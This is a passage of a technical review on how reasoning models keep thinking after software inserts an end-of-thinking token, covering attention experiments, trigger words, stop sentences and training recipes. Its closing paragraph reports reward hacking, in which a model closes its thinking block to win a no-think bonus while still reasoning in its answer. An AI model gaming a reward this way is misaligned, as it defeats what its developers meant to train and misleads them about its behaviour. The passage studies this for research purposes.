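The attention weights are harder to interpret. In the last layer, the most attended token was always the word "user", which marks the start of the user's message. It received 15.78% of the attention when QwQ-32B answered at once and 20.56% when it thought again and wrote a second end-of-thinking token. Zhu and colleagues read this as a stronger focus on the question. But "user" comes before the question, and attention only reaches backwards, so the word's internal state can't contain anything about what was asked. Language models also often give much of their attention to the first few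 tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. The extra five points may have gone to "user" because no other token was more relevant.

Their second comparison is more persuasive. They added up the attention to every token in the user's message and to every token in the prefilled thinking block. The model attended more to the prefilled block when it answered immediately and more to the user's message when it resumed thinking. The total for the user's message still includes the word "user", so it overstates the attention to the question itself.

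The only causal test is in the later revision, where blocking attention to the question made QwQ-32B answer immediately in some cases where it had otherwise resumed thinking. In those cases, the model evidently needs access to the question to resume reasoning about it, but the result doesn't show why it resumes on some questions and not on others.

### Raising attention to the inserted token

Koh and colleagues tested a more specific idea, that reasoning resumes because later text gives too little attention to the inserted token. They added a constant $\alpha$ to the score of that token, at position $I$, in every layer and head and for every token of the answering phase:

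$$\tilde{s}_{i,I} = s_{i,I} + \alpha \quad \text{for all } i > I.$$

If the token's original weight is $a$, its new weight is

$$\tilde{a} = \frac{a e^{\alpha}}{1 - a + a e^{\alpha}}.$$

A token with 1% of a head's attention would get about 7% at $\alpha = 2$ and about 36% at $\alpha = 4$. Negative values of $\alpha$ reduce its share. In every comparison, the researchers kept the thinking and the exit points fixed and regenerated only the answering phase.

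They first varied $\alpha$ on R1-Distill-14B and Qwen3-14B with DEER, the early-exit method that waits for a confident trial answer. Moderate positive values reduced regeneration and shortened the answering phase. Results improved only up to about 4, and at 8 the distilled models' output became unstable. Values down to −256 removed practically all attention to the token. Accuracy mostly held up, but regeneration and answer length rose substantially.

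Moderate negative values fit the idea less well. At $\alpha = -4$, R1-Distill-14B's average answering phase grew from 1,252 to 1,658 tokens, as expected, but its regeneration rate fell from 16.3% to 13.3%. Most of that fall comes from the AIME, where responses with a regenerated token dropped from eight to three.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether extra attention to other tokens would have the same effect. They tried three positions: the opening marker of the thinking block, the token ten places before the inserted one, and the token directly before it, which is usually a line break. Raising attention to the first two did not clearly reduce regeneration, and raising it to the third increased regeneration and made answers longer. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. This is good causal evidence that attention to the end-of-thinking token in particular affects what follows.

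The main experiment covered four models and two early-exit methods. Koh and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$ for R1-Distill-14B and $\alpha = 2$ for the others.

| Model | Method | Regeneration rate | Answering tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DEER | 2.2% → 0.1% | 1,059 → 557 | 42.5% → 48.0% |
| | DynaSoR | 2.5% → 0.0% | 1,127 → 386 | 43.2% → 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-14B | DEER | 16.3% → 3.8% | 1,252 → 667 | 73.3% → 75.1% |
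| | DynaSoR | 28.4% → 13.0% | 1,761 → 1,065 | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.3% → 0.2% | 917 → 832 | 82.9% → 82.6% |
| | DynaSoR | 2.8% → 1.5% | 1,786 → 1,297 | 73.3% → 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9% → 28.0% | 2,282 → 2,213 | 83.2% → 81.1% |
| | DynaSoR | 22.8% → 14.8% | 2,055 → 1,615 | 84.2% → 80.3% |

### Is QwQ-32B different?

With DEER, the regeneration rate fell by three quarters in R1-Distill-14B but by only about a sixth in QwQ-32B. Koh and colleagues conclude that QwQ-32B regenerates the token mainly because of a learned tendency, which extra attention doesn't remove. They point out that QwQ-32B, unlike the other models, also regenerated the token in most responses when its thinking was skipped altogether.

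The comparison isn't fair as it stands, because the distilled model got the stronger setting. The paper's appendix contains results for both strengths, from which one can calculate the averages for DEER:

| Strength | R1-Distill-14B: regeneration rate | R1-Distill-14B: answering tokens | QwQ-32B: regeneration rate | QwQ-32B: answering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 16.3% | 1,252 | 33.9% | 2,282 |
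| $\alpha = 2$ | 9.3% | 1,281 | 28.0% | 2,213 |
| $\alpha = 4$ | 3.8% | 667 | 18.2% | 2,340 |

The two models still differ at equal strength, but by less than in the headline figures. At $\alpha = 4$, QwQ-32B's regeneration rate fell by almost half.

The last column is a bigger problem for the attention account. QwQ-32B wrote far fewer second tokens at $\alpha = 4$, but its answering phase was no shorter. The added attention seems to have suppressed the second token without stopping the model from writing the text that used to come before it. The result also doesn't look like the removal of a mere formatting habit, which should have shortened the answer.

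Some responses that count as improvements under the regeneration rate never finished. In one example, a MATH500 question asks which of five equations has the largest solution. Without the added attention, R1-Distill-14B resumed its reasoning, wrote a second end-of-thinking token and gave the right answer after 2,370 tokens. With the added attention, it repeated "Wait, let me continue." until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens.

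### What the suppressed reasoning was worth

Koh and colleagues also split R1-Distill-14B's responses by whether they had originally contained a regenerated token. With $\alpha = 4$, accuracy on the responses that had contained one fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH500 (99 responses) and from 84.1% to 68.2% on GSM8K (44 responses). Accuracy on the others, a much larger group, rose by two or three points on both benchmarks, so the model's overall accuracy went up.

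The losses in the affected group fit their suggestion that renewed reasoning partly makes up for the reasoning an early exit cut off. In one example, the model had to find the minimum of a sum of three square roots. Without added attention on the inserted token, it wrote 4,379 more tokens after the exit and found the correct value, $70\sqrt{2}$. With added attention, it answered after 677 tokens with an incorrect value, $10\sqrt{65}$.

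Grouping responses by their original outcome exaggerates how selective the intervention is. If a group was chosen because every response in it regenerated the token, its regeneration rate starts at 100% and can't rise. Almost any disturbance would change some of those responses and lower the rate. The control positions are better evidence because they let us compare one disturbance with another.

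The experiment also doesn't establish the hypothesis. Koh and colleagues showed that more attention to the token helps, but not that the token normally gets less attention in the responses that fail. More attention could help even if a lack of it didn't cause the failures.

### Does the token carry the reasoning?

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkLess*, had already studied attention to the end-of-thinking token when thinking finished normally. They plotted the attention weights for a GSM8K question in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In the early layers, attention was spread across the whole thinking block, while in deeper layers it concentrated on the boundary markers, especially the end-of-thinking token. They propose that the model gradually compresses its reasoning into that token, so that the answer can draw on the token instead of the steps.

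In a second measurement, Li and colleagues inserted the token after every 16 tokens of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and compared the token's internal states in the last layer. Neighbouring states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, which they take to mean that later reasoning adds little new information. But these are states of the same token in the same role, so they would probably be similar even if the reasoning differed. Comparing them with states from unrelated questions would show how much of the similarity depends on the content.

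Both measurements are correlational, and the method that Li and colleagues built on them weakens the interpretation. *ThinkLess* inserts the token directly after the opening marker, before there is any reasoning to compress. Li and colleagues suggest that the models still answer well because the token acts as a "semantic anchor" that stands for reasoning done silently. On GSM8K, though, the 7B model still wrote 235 tokens on average, enough for a short worked solution, so the visible answer can explain the accuracy without any silent reasoning.

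If answers do normally rely on the token, weak attention to an inserted one would plausibly explain why it fails, and the two attention studies would support each other. Nobody has yet made both measurements on the same model. There is separate causal evidence that attention to the closed block matters in hybrid models. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identified a small set of attention heads that keep Qwen3 in no-think mode by attending to the empty block.

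### Trigger words around the token

The text next to the token can matter as much as the token itself. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that many models nearly always begin their reasoning with the same word, usually "Okay". In Qwen3-8B, later tokens attended most to that word in thinking mode, and to the line break after the end-of-thinking token in no-think mode.

One experiment tested whether these tokens cause the behaviour by changing the start of the reply. It measured accuracy on MATH500, the AIME exams from 2022 to 2024, and GPQA, as well as how often "Wait" appeared.

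| Start of Qwen3-8B's reply | MATH500 | AIME | GPQA | "Wait" on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed empty block | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 447 |
| Closed empty block, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% | 19,360 |
| Opening marker, then "Okay" (normal thinking) | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% | 40,342 |
| "Okay" without any marker | 94.1% | 72.7% | 59.3% | 40,407 |
| An invented "reason" marker, then "Okay" | 94.0% | 72.7% | 56.6% | 38,067 |

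Adding "Okay" after the closed thinking block raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME from 21.3% to 55.3%, about two thirds of the way to its accuracy with normal thinking. "Okay" worked as well without a thinking marker as with one, so the model doesn't need an open thinking block to start long reasoning. The closed block still had some effect, because the model used "Wait" about half as often with the block before "Okay" as without it.

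The researchers changed the text itself, so this is causal evidence about the words. Their attention maps are weaker evidence for the claim because they are correlational. The maps show where attention fell in each format, but not whether "Okay" works because of the attention it receives or because the model has learned to continue with informal working after reading "Okay" in that position.

The trigger word depends on the training data. DASD-4B-Thinking, another Alibaba model, learned from reasoning that begins with "We need", and its attention concentrated on "We". Yang, Wang and colleagues combined a closed block with the matching trigger, followed by reasoning of intermediate length, and compared the results on MATH500:

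| Model | Closed block only | With "We" | With "Okay" | Normal thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASD-4B-Thinking | 82.4% | 88.8% | not reported | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 82.2% | 92.3% | 94.6% |

"We" had little effect on Qwen3-8B, whose average response was 1,104 tokens, compared with the no-think length of 1,013. With "Okay", the average was 2,753. The same word can therefore start reasoning in one model but not in another, which fits a learned pattern better than a general property of the architecture.

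These results suggest that the first word after an inserted token helps determine whether the model resumes reasoning. When QwQ-32B resumed thinking about the tower of blocks, it began with "Okay", and R1-Distill-14B began with "Wait" after DEER stopped it in the divisor problem. If the software samples such a word, more reasoning will probably follow. The answer prefill that Lei and colleagues tested favors an answer instead by fixing its first words. However, the first word may only reflect an existing tendency to resume reasoning. To test whether the word itself has an effect, researchers would have to take responses that resumed reasoning on their own, replace only the first word and see whether the reasoning still resumed.

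The token's effect also depends on its usual surroundings. *Local Residual Controllers for Thinking-Mode Entry in Open Language Models*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, reports that imitation or misplaced closing markers didn't reproduce the normal no-think state in Qwen3.5-4B.

### What makes a model write the token itself

An informal analysis of Qwen3-1.7B from July 2026 examines why a model writes the end-of-thinking token at all. Its author first looked for the earliest point in each chain of reasoning from which the model would always answer correctly if forced to answer. On GSM8K this point usually came long before the end, although the author puts it at about halfway in one passage and at about 30% in another.

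The author then broke down the final score of the end-of-thinking token into contributions from each part of the model. One feed-forward network, in layer 27 of 28, supplied about 40% of the score, and the eight largest contributors, mostly feed-forward networks, together supplied 71%. Attention heads contributed very little directly. The score stayed low through most of the reasoning, even after the answer was settled, and jumped when the model wrote its final answer.

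One experiment tested what these networks respond to by placing the model's own closing sentence, such as "So the final answer is 723", in the middle of the reasoning.

| Sentence placed in the reasoning | End-of-thinking token is the most probable next token |
|---|---|
| The model's answer, after the answer is settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's answer, before the answer is settled | 16% |
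| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A random sentence that isn't an answer | 0% |

The author calls the networks a "termination circuit" and argues that they check whether a stated answer matches the one the model has already calculated. The inserted sentences are strong causal evidence that both stating an answer and the content of that answer matter. The evidence for a comparison with an internally calculated answer is weaker, because the written reasoning may already contain the number by the time the model settles on it. The networks could then be responding to agreement between the stated answer and the earlier text. It is also odd that another problem's answer worked more often than an altered number, since neither matches the calculated answer.

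Disabling the four most important networks at the ends of sentences left the model unable to stop, but its text remained coherent. This shows that the model needs these networks to write the token, though they are so close to the output that they may only be passing on a result from earlier layers. Copying the internal state from the real stopping point to an earlier point made the model stop there in about 99% of cases. The complete state near the end of the model practically determines the next token, so a high rate was almost guaranteed and is not very informative.

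No single direction tested in the internal state could trigger stopping by itself. The best one recovered about 20% of the effect of copying the whole state. Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small-24B have similar late networks.

Software that inserts the token bypasses this mechanism, so the analysis can't directly explain why the reasoning resumes, but it does help explain how the renewed reasoning ends. Koh and colleagues found that R1-Distill-14B usually wrote a boxed answer immediately before the regenerated token. One would expect this if the model has similar networks, because stating a settled answer makes another end-of-thinking token likely, whether or not the thinking block is formally closed.

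### Do the accounts fit together?

Most of these findings concern different steps of the same process, so they can be combined. An early exit interrupts the model's reasoning before it is ready to stop. Later text gives the inserted token some attention, but perhaps not enough to outweigh the unfinished reasoning. A word such as "Wait" then makes more reasoning likely, and when the model eventually states an answer, it writes the end-of-thinking token again. However, the evidence for these steps comes from QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-14B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, respectively, and no study has followed all of them in one model.

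The claim that attention matters is compatible with the finding that feed-forward networks supply most of the token's score. Attention can bring the relevant information to the current position, and a later feed-forward network can turn it into a prediction. The line break after the token can also take in information from the token and pass it on, which may explain the apparent disagreement over which of the two positions is important.

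Regeneration of the inserted token seems to depend more on how much reasoning is missing than on how much text competes with the token for attention. In a simple version of the attention account, a long thinking block might leave less attention for the token because the weights must add up to 1. That could explain why R1-Distill-14B never regenerated the token when its thinking was skipped but often did when DEER cut it off midway. It would also suggest less regeneration after very early exits, which leave less competing text. But on MATH500, Koh and colleagues found the most regeneration where DEER had removed the largest share of the thinking.

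None of the accounts explains why R1-Distill-14B resumes reasoning so much more often than R1-Distill-1.5B, which was trained on the same kind of data. The smaller model may fail differently. Of its 29 DEER responses with "Wait" in the answering phase, 20 ran to the token limit without a second end-of-thinking token. Raising attention to the inserted token nearly halved the average length of its answering phase, even though regeneration was already rare. Weak attention might therefore lead to a second token in the larger model and repetition up to the token limit in the smaller one, but this wouldn't explain why they react differently.

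Qwen3-14B gave long answers when its thinking block was skipped. The token may well have taken effect there, with the model moving on to an answer that contained the reasoning. This is a guess, because Koh and colleagues report only the model's output for that condition.

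## What stops the reasoning more reliably without retraining, and at what cost?

Raising a model's attention to the inserted token makes it stop more often, but vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, doesn't allow this. Koh and colleagues therefore also tested changes that require controlling only the text or which tokens the model may write. The most reliable was adding a single sentence announcing the final answer before the end-of-thinking token.

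### Changing the text around the token

All these tests used R1-Distill-14B with DEER. The thinking and exit points stayed the same, and the model regenerated only the answering phase. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| What the software did | Regeneration rate | Answering tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted the end-of-thinking token alone | 16.3% | 1,252 | 73.3% |
| Added a second end-of-thinking token | 4.4% | 761 | 73.3% |
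| Added a sentence before the token | 0.1% | 444 | 74.6% |
| Started an answer box after the token | 1.6% | 136 | 74.2% |
| Added "Final Answer" and started a box after the token | 5.2% | 118 | 73.6% |
| Banned the model from writing the token again | 0% | 2,189 | 69.4% |

The second token came after the usual blank line. When the software put the two tokens side by side instead, the regeneration rate was 6.4%, so the layout also matters. Koh and colleagues see this as support for their attention account, because later text has two such tokens to attend to. But the second token also resembles a regenerated one, and an ordinary reply usually follows a regenerated token. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

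The added sentence refers to the reasoning so far and ends "I will now present my final answer." Only two of the 2,087 responses contained a regenerated token with this sentence, compared with 178 without it. The answering phase averaged fewer than the 547 tokens that the model writes after uninterrupted thinking. Based on the published counts, the sentence raises DEER's total saving from 4% to 21%, with accuracy 2.3 points below normal thinking. On the AIME, DEER made responses 10% longer than normal without the sentence and 13% shorter with it.

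The sentence and the ban both brought the regeneration rate to about zero, but on MATH500 the sentence shortened the answering phase from 835 tokens to 292, while the ban lengthened it to 2,726. The sentence makes an answer the likely continuation, whereas the ban only removes the token that usually ends the model's renewed reasoning, so the reasoning continues. Anyone who tunes a method to lower the regeneration rate should therefore also check the length and accuracy of the answers.

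Starting an answer box leaves the model little room to write anything but the answer, which averaged three tokens on GPQA-Diamond and five on AMC 2023. Accuracy held up, unlike with the prefilled answers Lei and colleagues tested. With the answer box, the model had already reasoned, and DEER had usually obtained a confident trial answer using almost the same prompt. However, the user gets no explanation, and the template only suits questions with a short answer.

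Koh and colleagues report these tests only for R1-Distill-14B, so it isn't clear that the sentence would work on QwQ-32B, which regenerates the token more often with DEER. QwQ-32B often resumed thinking after the NoThinking prefill, which also puts a sentence before the token. But the prefilled thinking block contained no reasoning, which may have mattered more than the sentence's wording.

### Stop sentences at a token limit

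Qwen3's thinking budget uses a similar sentence, which also mentions that time is short. *REChart* (2026), which tests models on editing charts, adds only "Time is up." before the token. Such wording could itself affect the answer, so *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", compares Qwen3's sentence with a limit that adds only the token.

Recent versions of vLLM can force a model out of its thinking after a set number of tokens, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Mellum2's developers needed this feature to evaluate the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which never closed the thinking block on some prompts and scored close to zero without a limit. They chose a generous limit of 32,000 tokens, which mainly catches responses that would otherwise never end.

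A limit on thinking also has to leave room for the answer. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared capping the whole response at 512 tokens with ending the thinking after 512 tokens and allowing 1,500 more for the answer. With the second limit, the share of Qwen3-14B's GSM8K responses that ran out of tokens was 53 percentage points lower. The extra 1,500 tokens could account for much of that difference, so little can be concluded about the effect of the forced stop itself.

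Tighter limits can greatly reduce accuracy on hard tasks. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on a cooperative task involving a simulated bomb. The model succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with at most 4,096 thinking tokens and 59.7% with no limit. Timeouts fell from 75 with thinking off to 41 with limited thinking, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

The software can also warn the model before it reaches the limit. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many tokens a question needs, then interrupts the thinking at least every 250 tokens with a message giving the number used and the number left. If no answer has appeared by the limit, it adds a final message and permits only tokens that fit the expected answer format. This constrained decoding prevents any further reasoning except what fits inside the answer.

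| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with reminders and forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 94% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 80% | 79% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 92% | 80% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 73% | 81% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50% | 80% |

The two strongest models lost 12 and 14 points, while the weakest gained 30. Oddly, these five very different models all finished within a point of 80%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The reminders seem to help. For R1-Distill-1.5B, Pu and colleagues compared the full method with forcing an answer without warning. The reminders improved results by 6% on MATH500 and 18% on very easy mathematics questions, but made little difference on GPQA and a set of logic puzzles.

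### Suppressing "Wait"

Another approach shortens the reasoning by banning the words that prolong it, without manipulating the end-of-thinking token. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) call their version NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They collected words that appeared frequently in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on the AIME 2025, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively" and "check". For each model, they found every token containing one of these words, excluded accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh", and gave the rest such low scores that the model almost never writes them.

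The model can still check its work, but it has to use different words. On three mathematics competitions, QwQ-32B's output shrank by 16% to 31%, and its accuracy changed by −2.0 to +4.3 points. NoThinking reduced the same model's output by 43% to 46% but lowered its accuracy by 19 to 27 points. With its thinking block closed, QwQ-32B still wrote about 8,000 tokens per AIME question.

*ThinkBrake* later tested NoWait as a baseline on six models, with less favourable results. Accuracy stayed within three points of normal on GSM8K and MATH500, but it fell in all 12 comparisons on the AIME 2024 and 2025, by nine points on average. Qwen3-32B lost 9 and 12 points on the two exams, whereas Wang, Feng and colleagues had measured a gain of 2.0 and a loss of 2.2. Each NoWait score on the AIME corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 30, which suggests a single run per exam. Each individual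 loss is therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain losses in all 12 comparisons.

Wang, Feng and colleagues had already found larger losses in distilled models, and they suggest that these models depend more on the reflection words in the reasoning they learned to imitate. On AIME 2025, the smaller, distilled Qwen3 models lost over 12 points more than Qwen3-32B. The division is less clear in the later test, where Qwen3-32B lost about as much as the smaller models.

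*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar ban on R1-Distill-1.5B. Average output over six mathematics benchmarks fell by 30.6%, from 6,105 to 4,234 tokens, and the average score barely changed (43.9 to 44.0). However, the experiment limited responses to 8,192 tokens. Writing less helps a model that often reaches that limit, which may have hidden some of the harm from suppressing useful checks.

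Ding and colleagues also inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that didn't contain the word. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. This supports the idea that a "Wait" just after an inserted end-of-thinking token leads to more reasoning, but none of these studies tested it by banning the word only in the answering phase.

### Choosing a better exit point

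The stopping rule in *ThinkBrake* inserts the end-of-thinking token when it is nearly as probable as the best alternative. A model computes a score $z$ for each token and turns the scores into probabilities at a sampling temperature $T$. The log ratio in the rule is then the difference between two scores divided by $T$, so the condition becomes

$$z_{\text{end}} + \tau T \ge z_{\text{other}}.$$

The rule is therefore equivalent to adding a small bonus to the end-of-thinking token's score at the end of each sentence and always choosing the highest-scoring token there. For the Qwen3 and R1-Distill models, the threshold $\tau$ was 0.1. Since $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$, the rule ended the reasoning only when the best alternative was at most 11% more probable than the end-of-thinking token, so the model was already close to stopping by itself. Phi-4-Reasoning needed a threshold of 2.5, which allows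 the best alternative to be about 12 times as probable.

The table gives average results on six mathematics and science benchmarks, together with those for NoWait.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, ThinkBrake | Thinking tokens saved | Accuracy, NoWait | Thinking tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.0% | 78.0% | 27.6% | 80.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 18.7% | 74.5% | 26.1% |
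| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 15.8% | 79.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 8.2% | 77.5% | 11.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 65.7% | 64.1% | 30.8% | 59.4% | 29.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 70.0% | 10.7% |

ThinkBrake reduced thinking tokens by 8% to 19% in four of the six models and left their accuracy about the same. The other two models had larger reductions but lost accuracy. These figures count only tokens inside the thinking block, so the real saving would be smaller if the models resumed reasoning in the answering phase. ThinkBrake waits until a model is almost ready to stop, which should lead to less resumed reasoning than an earlier cut, but the paper doesn't report how many tokens the models regenerated.

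In principle, a perfect stopping rule could save much more. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted the token at every sentence boundary in Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning and chose the best stopping point in hindsight. Average accuracy rose by 8% and thinking tokens fell by 72%. These figures are an optimistic bound, because a long response gives the model dozens of chances to reach the right answer, and only one has to succeed. The model may also have continued reasoning after some of the inserted tokens.

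*EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) uses a different signal. After each paragraph of reasoning, the software temporarily appends the end-of-thinking token and measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

This quantity, the entropy, is zero if one token is certain and large if many are plausible. The software keeps a running mean $M$ of $H$ and a running estimate $V$ of its variance,

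$$V \leftarrow (1-\beta)V + \beta(H-M)^2,$$

with $\beta$ around 0.2, and stops the thinking when $V$ falls below a threshold. Each check costs about as much as generating one extra token, whereas DEER has to generate a whole trial answer. On MATH500 and the AIME 2025, the method used 12% to 22% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. It also works when the reasoning model's probabilities are hidden, as long as its reasoning is visible. A 1.5B model could decide when to stop a 70B one, and a 4B model did the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

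Low entropy alone doesn't show that the model is ready to answer, since a model that was certain to write "Wait" would also have low entropy. In the main experiments, the software added "Final answer:" after the end-of-thinking token, both when it measured the entropy and when it asked for the answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues say they did this to keep the model from thinking further. Their accuracy figures support the choice of exit point, but don't show that the token would have stopped the reasoning by itself.

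When the model can't solve a question, the entropy may never settle, and the thinking then runs to the limit. The published savings for GPQA-Diamond cover only questions that the model eventually solved, so savings on the full set would be lower.

### Why a successful stop can lower accuracy

Resumed reasoning partly replaces what an early exit cut off, so preventing it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The clearest evidence is that R1-Distill-14B lost accuracy when Koh and colleagues added attention to the inserted token. The table covers only responses that originally contained a regenerated token with DEER, and it also includes a weaker setting.

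| Strength | MATH500 (99 responses): regeneration rate | MATH500: accuracy | GSM8K (44 responses): regeneration rate | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% | 100% | 84.1% |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 61.6% | 87.9% | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| $\alpha = 4$ | 19.2% | 79.8% | 4.5% | 68.2% |

On both benchmarks, accuracy fell further as the regeneration rate fell. At the stronger setting, the model got 12 fewer of the 99 MATH500 questions right, and its average answering phase shrank from 1,678 to 777 tokens. The added attention probably didn't cause this drop by damaging the model in general, since accuracy rose on the other responses.

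How much accuracy is lost depends on where the software stops the thinking. Little is lost if the model has already settled on the right answer, because further reasoning is mostly repetition. But if the model is halfway through a derivation, a more effective stop leaves it with less reasoning to base its answer on. Koh and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to exit points that came too early. This also explains why added attention lowered R1-Distill-14B's overall accuracy with DynaSoR, which cuts more of the thinking, but not with DEER.

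The transition sentence might have the same hidden drawback, but the published results don't separate the responses that would otherwise have resumed reasoning. DEER with the sentence scored 89.6% on MATH500 as a whole, compared with 91.4% for normal thinking, and used 43% fewer tokens in total. An operator could accept that trade-off for many purposes. But it would help to first check how often the model resumes reasoning without the sentence, because a high rate may mean that the exit rule is stopping the model too soon.

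## Can training make the off state hold?

Stop sentences and exit rules don't change a model's tendency to keep reasoning after its thinking block is closed. A developer who can retrain the model can try to make it reliably give a short answer at that point. Fine-tuning on the right examples partly works, often with some loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning tends to bring the reasoning back, because a model gets more questions right when it reasons in its answer.

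### How well do hybrid models separate the two modes?

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, by counting reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all responses.

| Benchmark | Measure | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
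| MATH500 | Tokens | 703 | 958 | 4,384 |
| | Reflection words | 0 | 646 | 83,703 |
| AIME 2024 | Tokens | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| | Reflection words | 0 | 184 | 12,184 |
| GPQA | Tokens | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 |
| | Reflection words | 0 | 616 | 66,152 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote 36% more than the older model on MATH500 and more than twice as much on the AIME. On one AIME problem about a triangle inside a circle, it wrote "Wait — this is not correct" partway through its steps and then answered 51. With thinking on, it gave the correct answer, 113.

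The reflection words are rarer than the totals suggest. The published accuracies are consistent with ten responses per question. If so, 646 reflection words is about one for every eight MATH500 responses, compared with roughly 17 per response with thinking on. Leakage doesn't explain all of the extra length, since the two models come from different generations and Qwen3-8B was far more accurate. A judge model found visible reasoning in 92% to 100% of the thinking-off responses from three Qwen3 models, but the example prompt in the paper asks for step-by-step reasoning, so a model that simply followed the prompt would score about the same.

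In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 80,000 examples, either all direct answers or a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. On MATH500, the model trained only on direct answers wrote 430 tokens on average and no reflection words. The hybrid model, trained on the mixture, averaged 2,971 tokens with thinking off and wrote 64,622 reflection words in total. It was also much more accurate (77.4% against 53.1%). The hybrid saw fewer than half as many direct answers, but that could hardly account for so many reflection words. The reasoning examples in the mixture must have also affected how it answered with thinking off.

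### Four training choices and their price

Wang and colleagues then tried to reduce the spillover. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics questions with two kinds of answer, long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and ordinary short solutions. They changed one feature of the training at a time. The table shows results on MATH500 with thinking off.

| Change in training | Examples | Tokens | Accuracy |
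|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | 20,000 → 140,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for the two kinds of answer | 40,000 | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
| | 80,000 | 1,086 → 885 | 63.2% → 56.1% |
| Twice as many short answers as long ones, instead of roughly equal numbers | 80,000 | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Long reasoning alone first, then the mixture | 80,000 | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |
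| | 140,000 | 776 → 586 | 63.9% → 63.6% |

Every change shortened the answers. The paper describes accuracy as largely stable, but that is true of only some of its results. Training in two phases lowered accuracy by 11 points with 80,000 examples and by 19 points with 40,000, and the drop disappeared only at 140,000. Using different questions for the two kinds of answer made little difference to answer length in Llama-3.1-8B.

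Adding short answers to the training data can also reduce accuracy when thinking is on. With four short answers for every long one, Qwen2.5 scored 20.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 27.7% for the roughly equal mixture. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 20.3% to 5.3%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that learning how to reason interferes with learning when not to if a model learns both together. They think the long reasoning examples dominate the training signal, so the model doesn't properly learn when to leave reasoning out. Training in two phases would help because the model already knows how to reason when the second phase begins. They haven't tested this explanation directly. Qwen Team used the same order for Qwen3, which still produces a little reasoning in its off state.

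Their final recipe uses 140,000 examples and trains in two phases. It keeps both kinds of answer for each question, because using each question only once would have left too few examples. Compared with ordinary training on 80,000 mixed examples, the recipe cut the average MATH500 answer with thinking off from 1,086 to 586 tokens and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. Judging by the table, more than half of the reduction in length came from the larger dataset.

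On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the same recipe cut answers from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, below the 66.3% of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With thinking off, the model from the older recipe had come close to its thinking-on accuracy of 84.7%, largely because it was still reasoning in its answers, which contained 24,653 reflection words.

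### Why reinforcement learning pushes the other way

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model with a closed thinking block solves a hard problem one time in ten when it responds briefly and three times in ten when it works through the problem and checks the result. The longer responses earn the reward three times as often, so training makes them more likely, even though the reward doesn't directly depend on length.

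The incentive grows if the developer also offers a bonus for skipping the thinking, as several training methods do to teach a model to choose when to think. A correct answer earns more if the model writes the end-of-thinking token as its first token than if it writes a full thinking block. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this leads to reward hacking, where a model collects a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model closes the block at once but still reasons in its answer, and it collects the bonus if the answer is correct.

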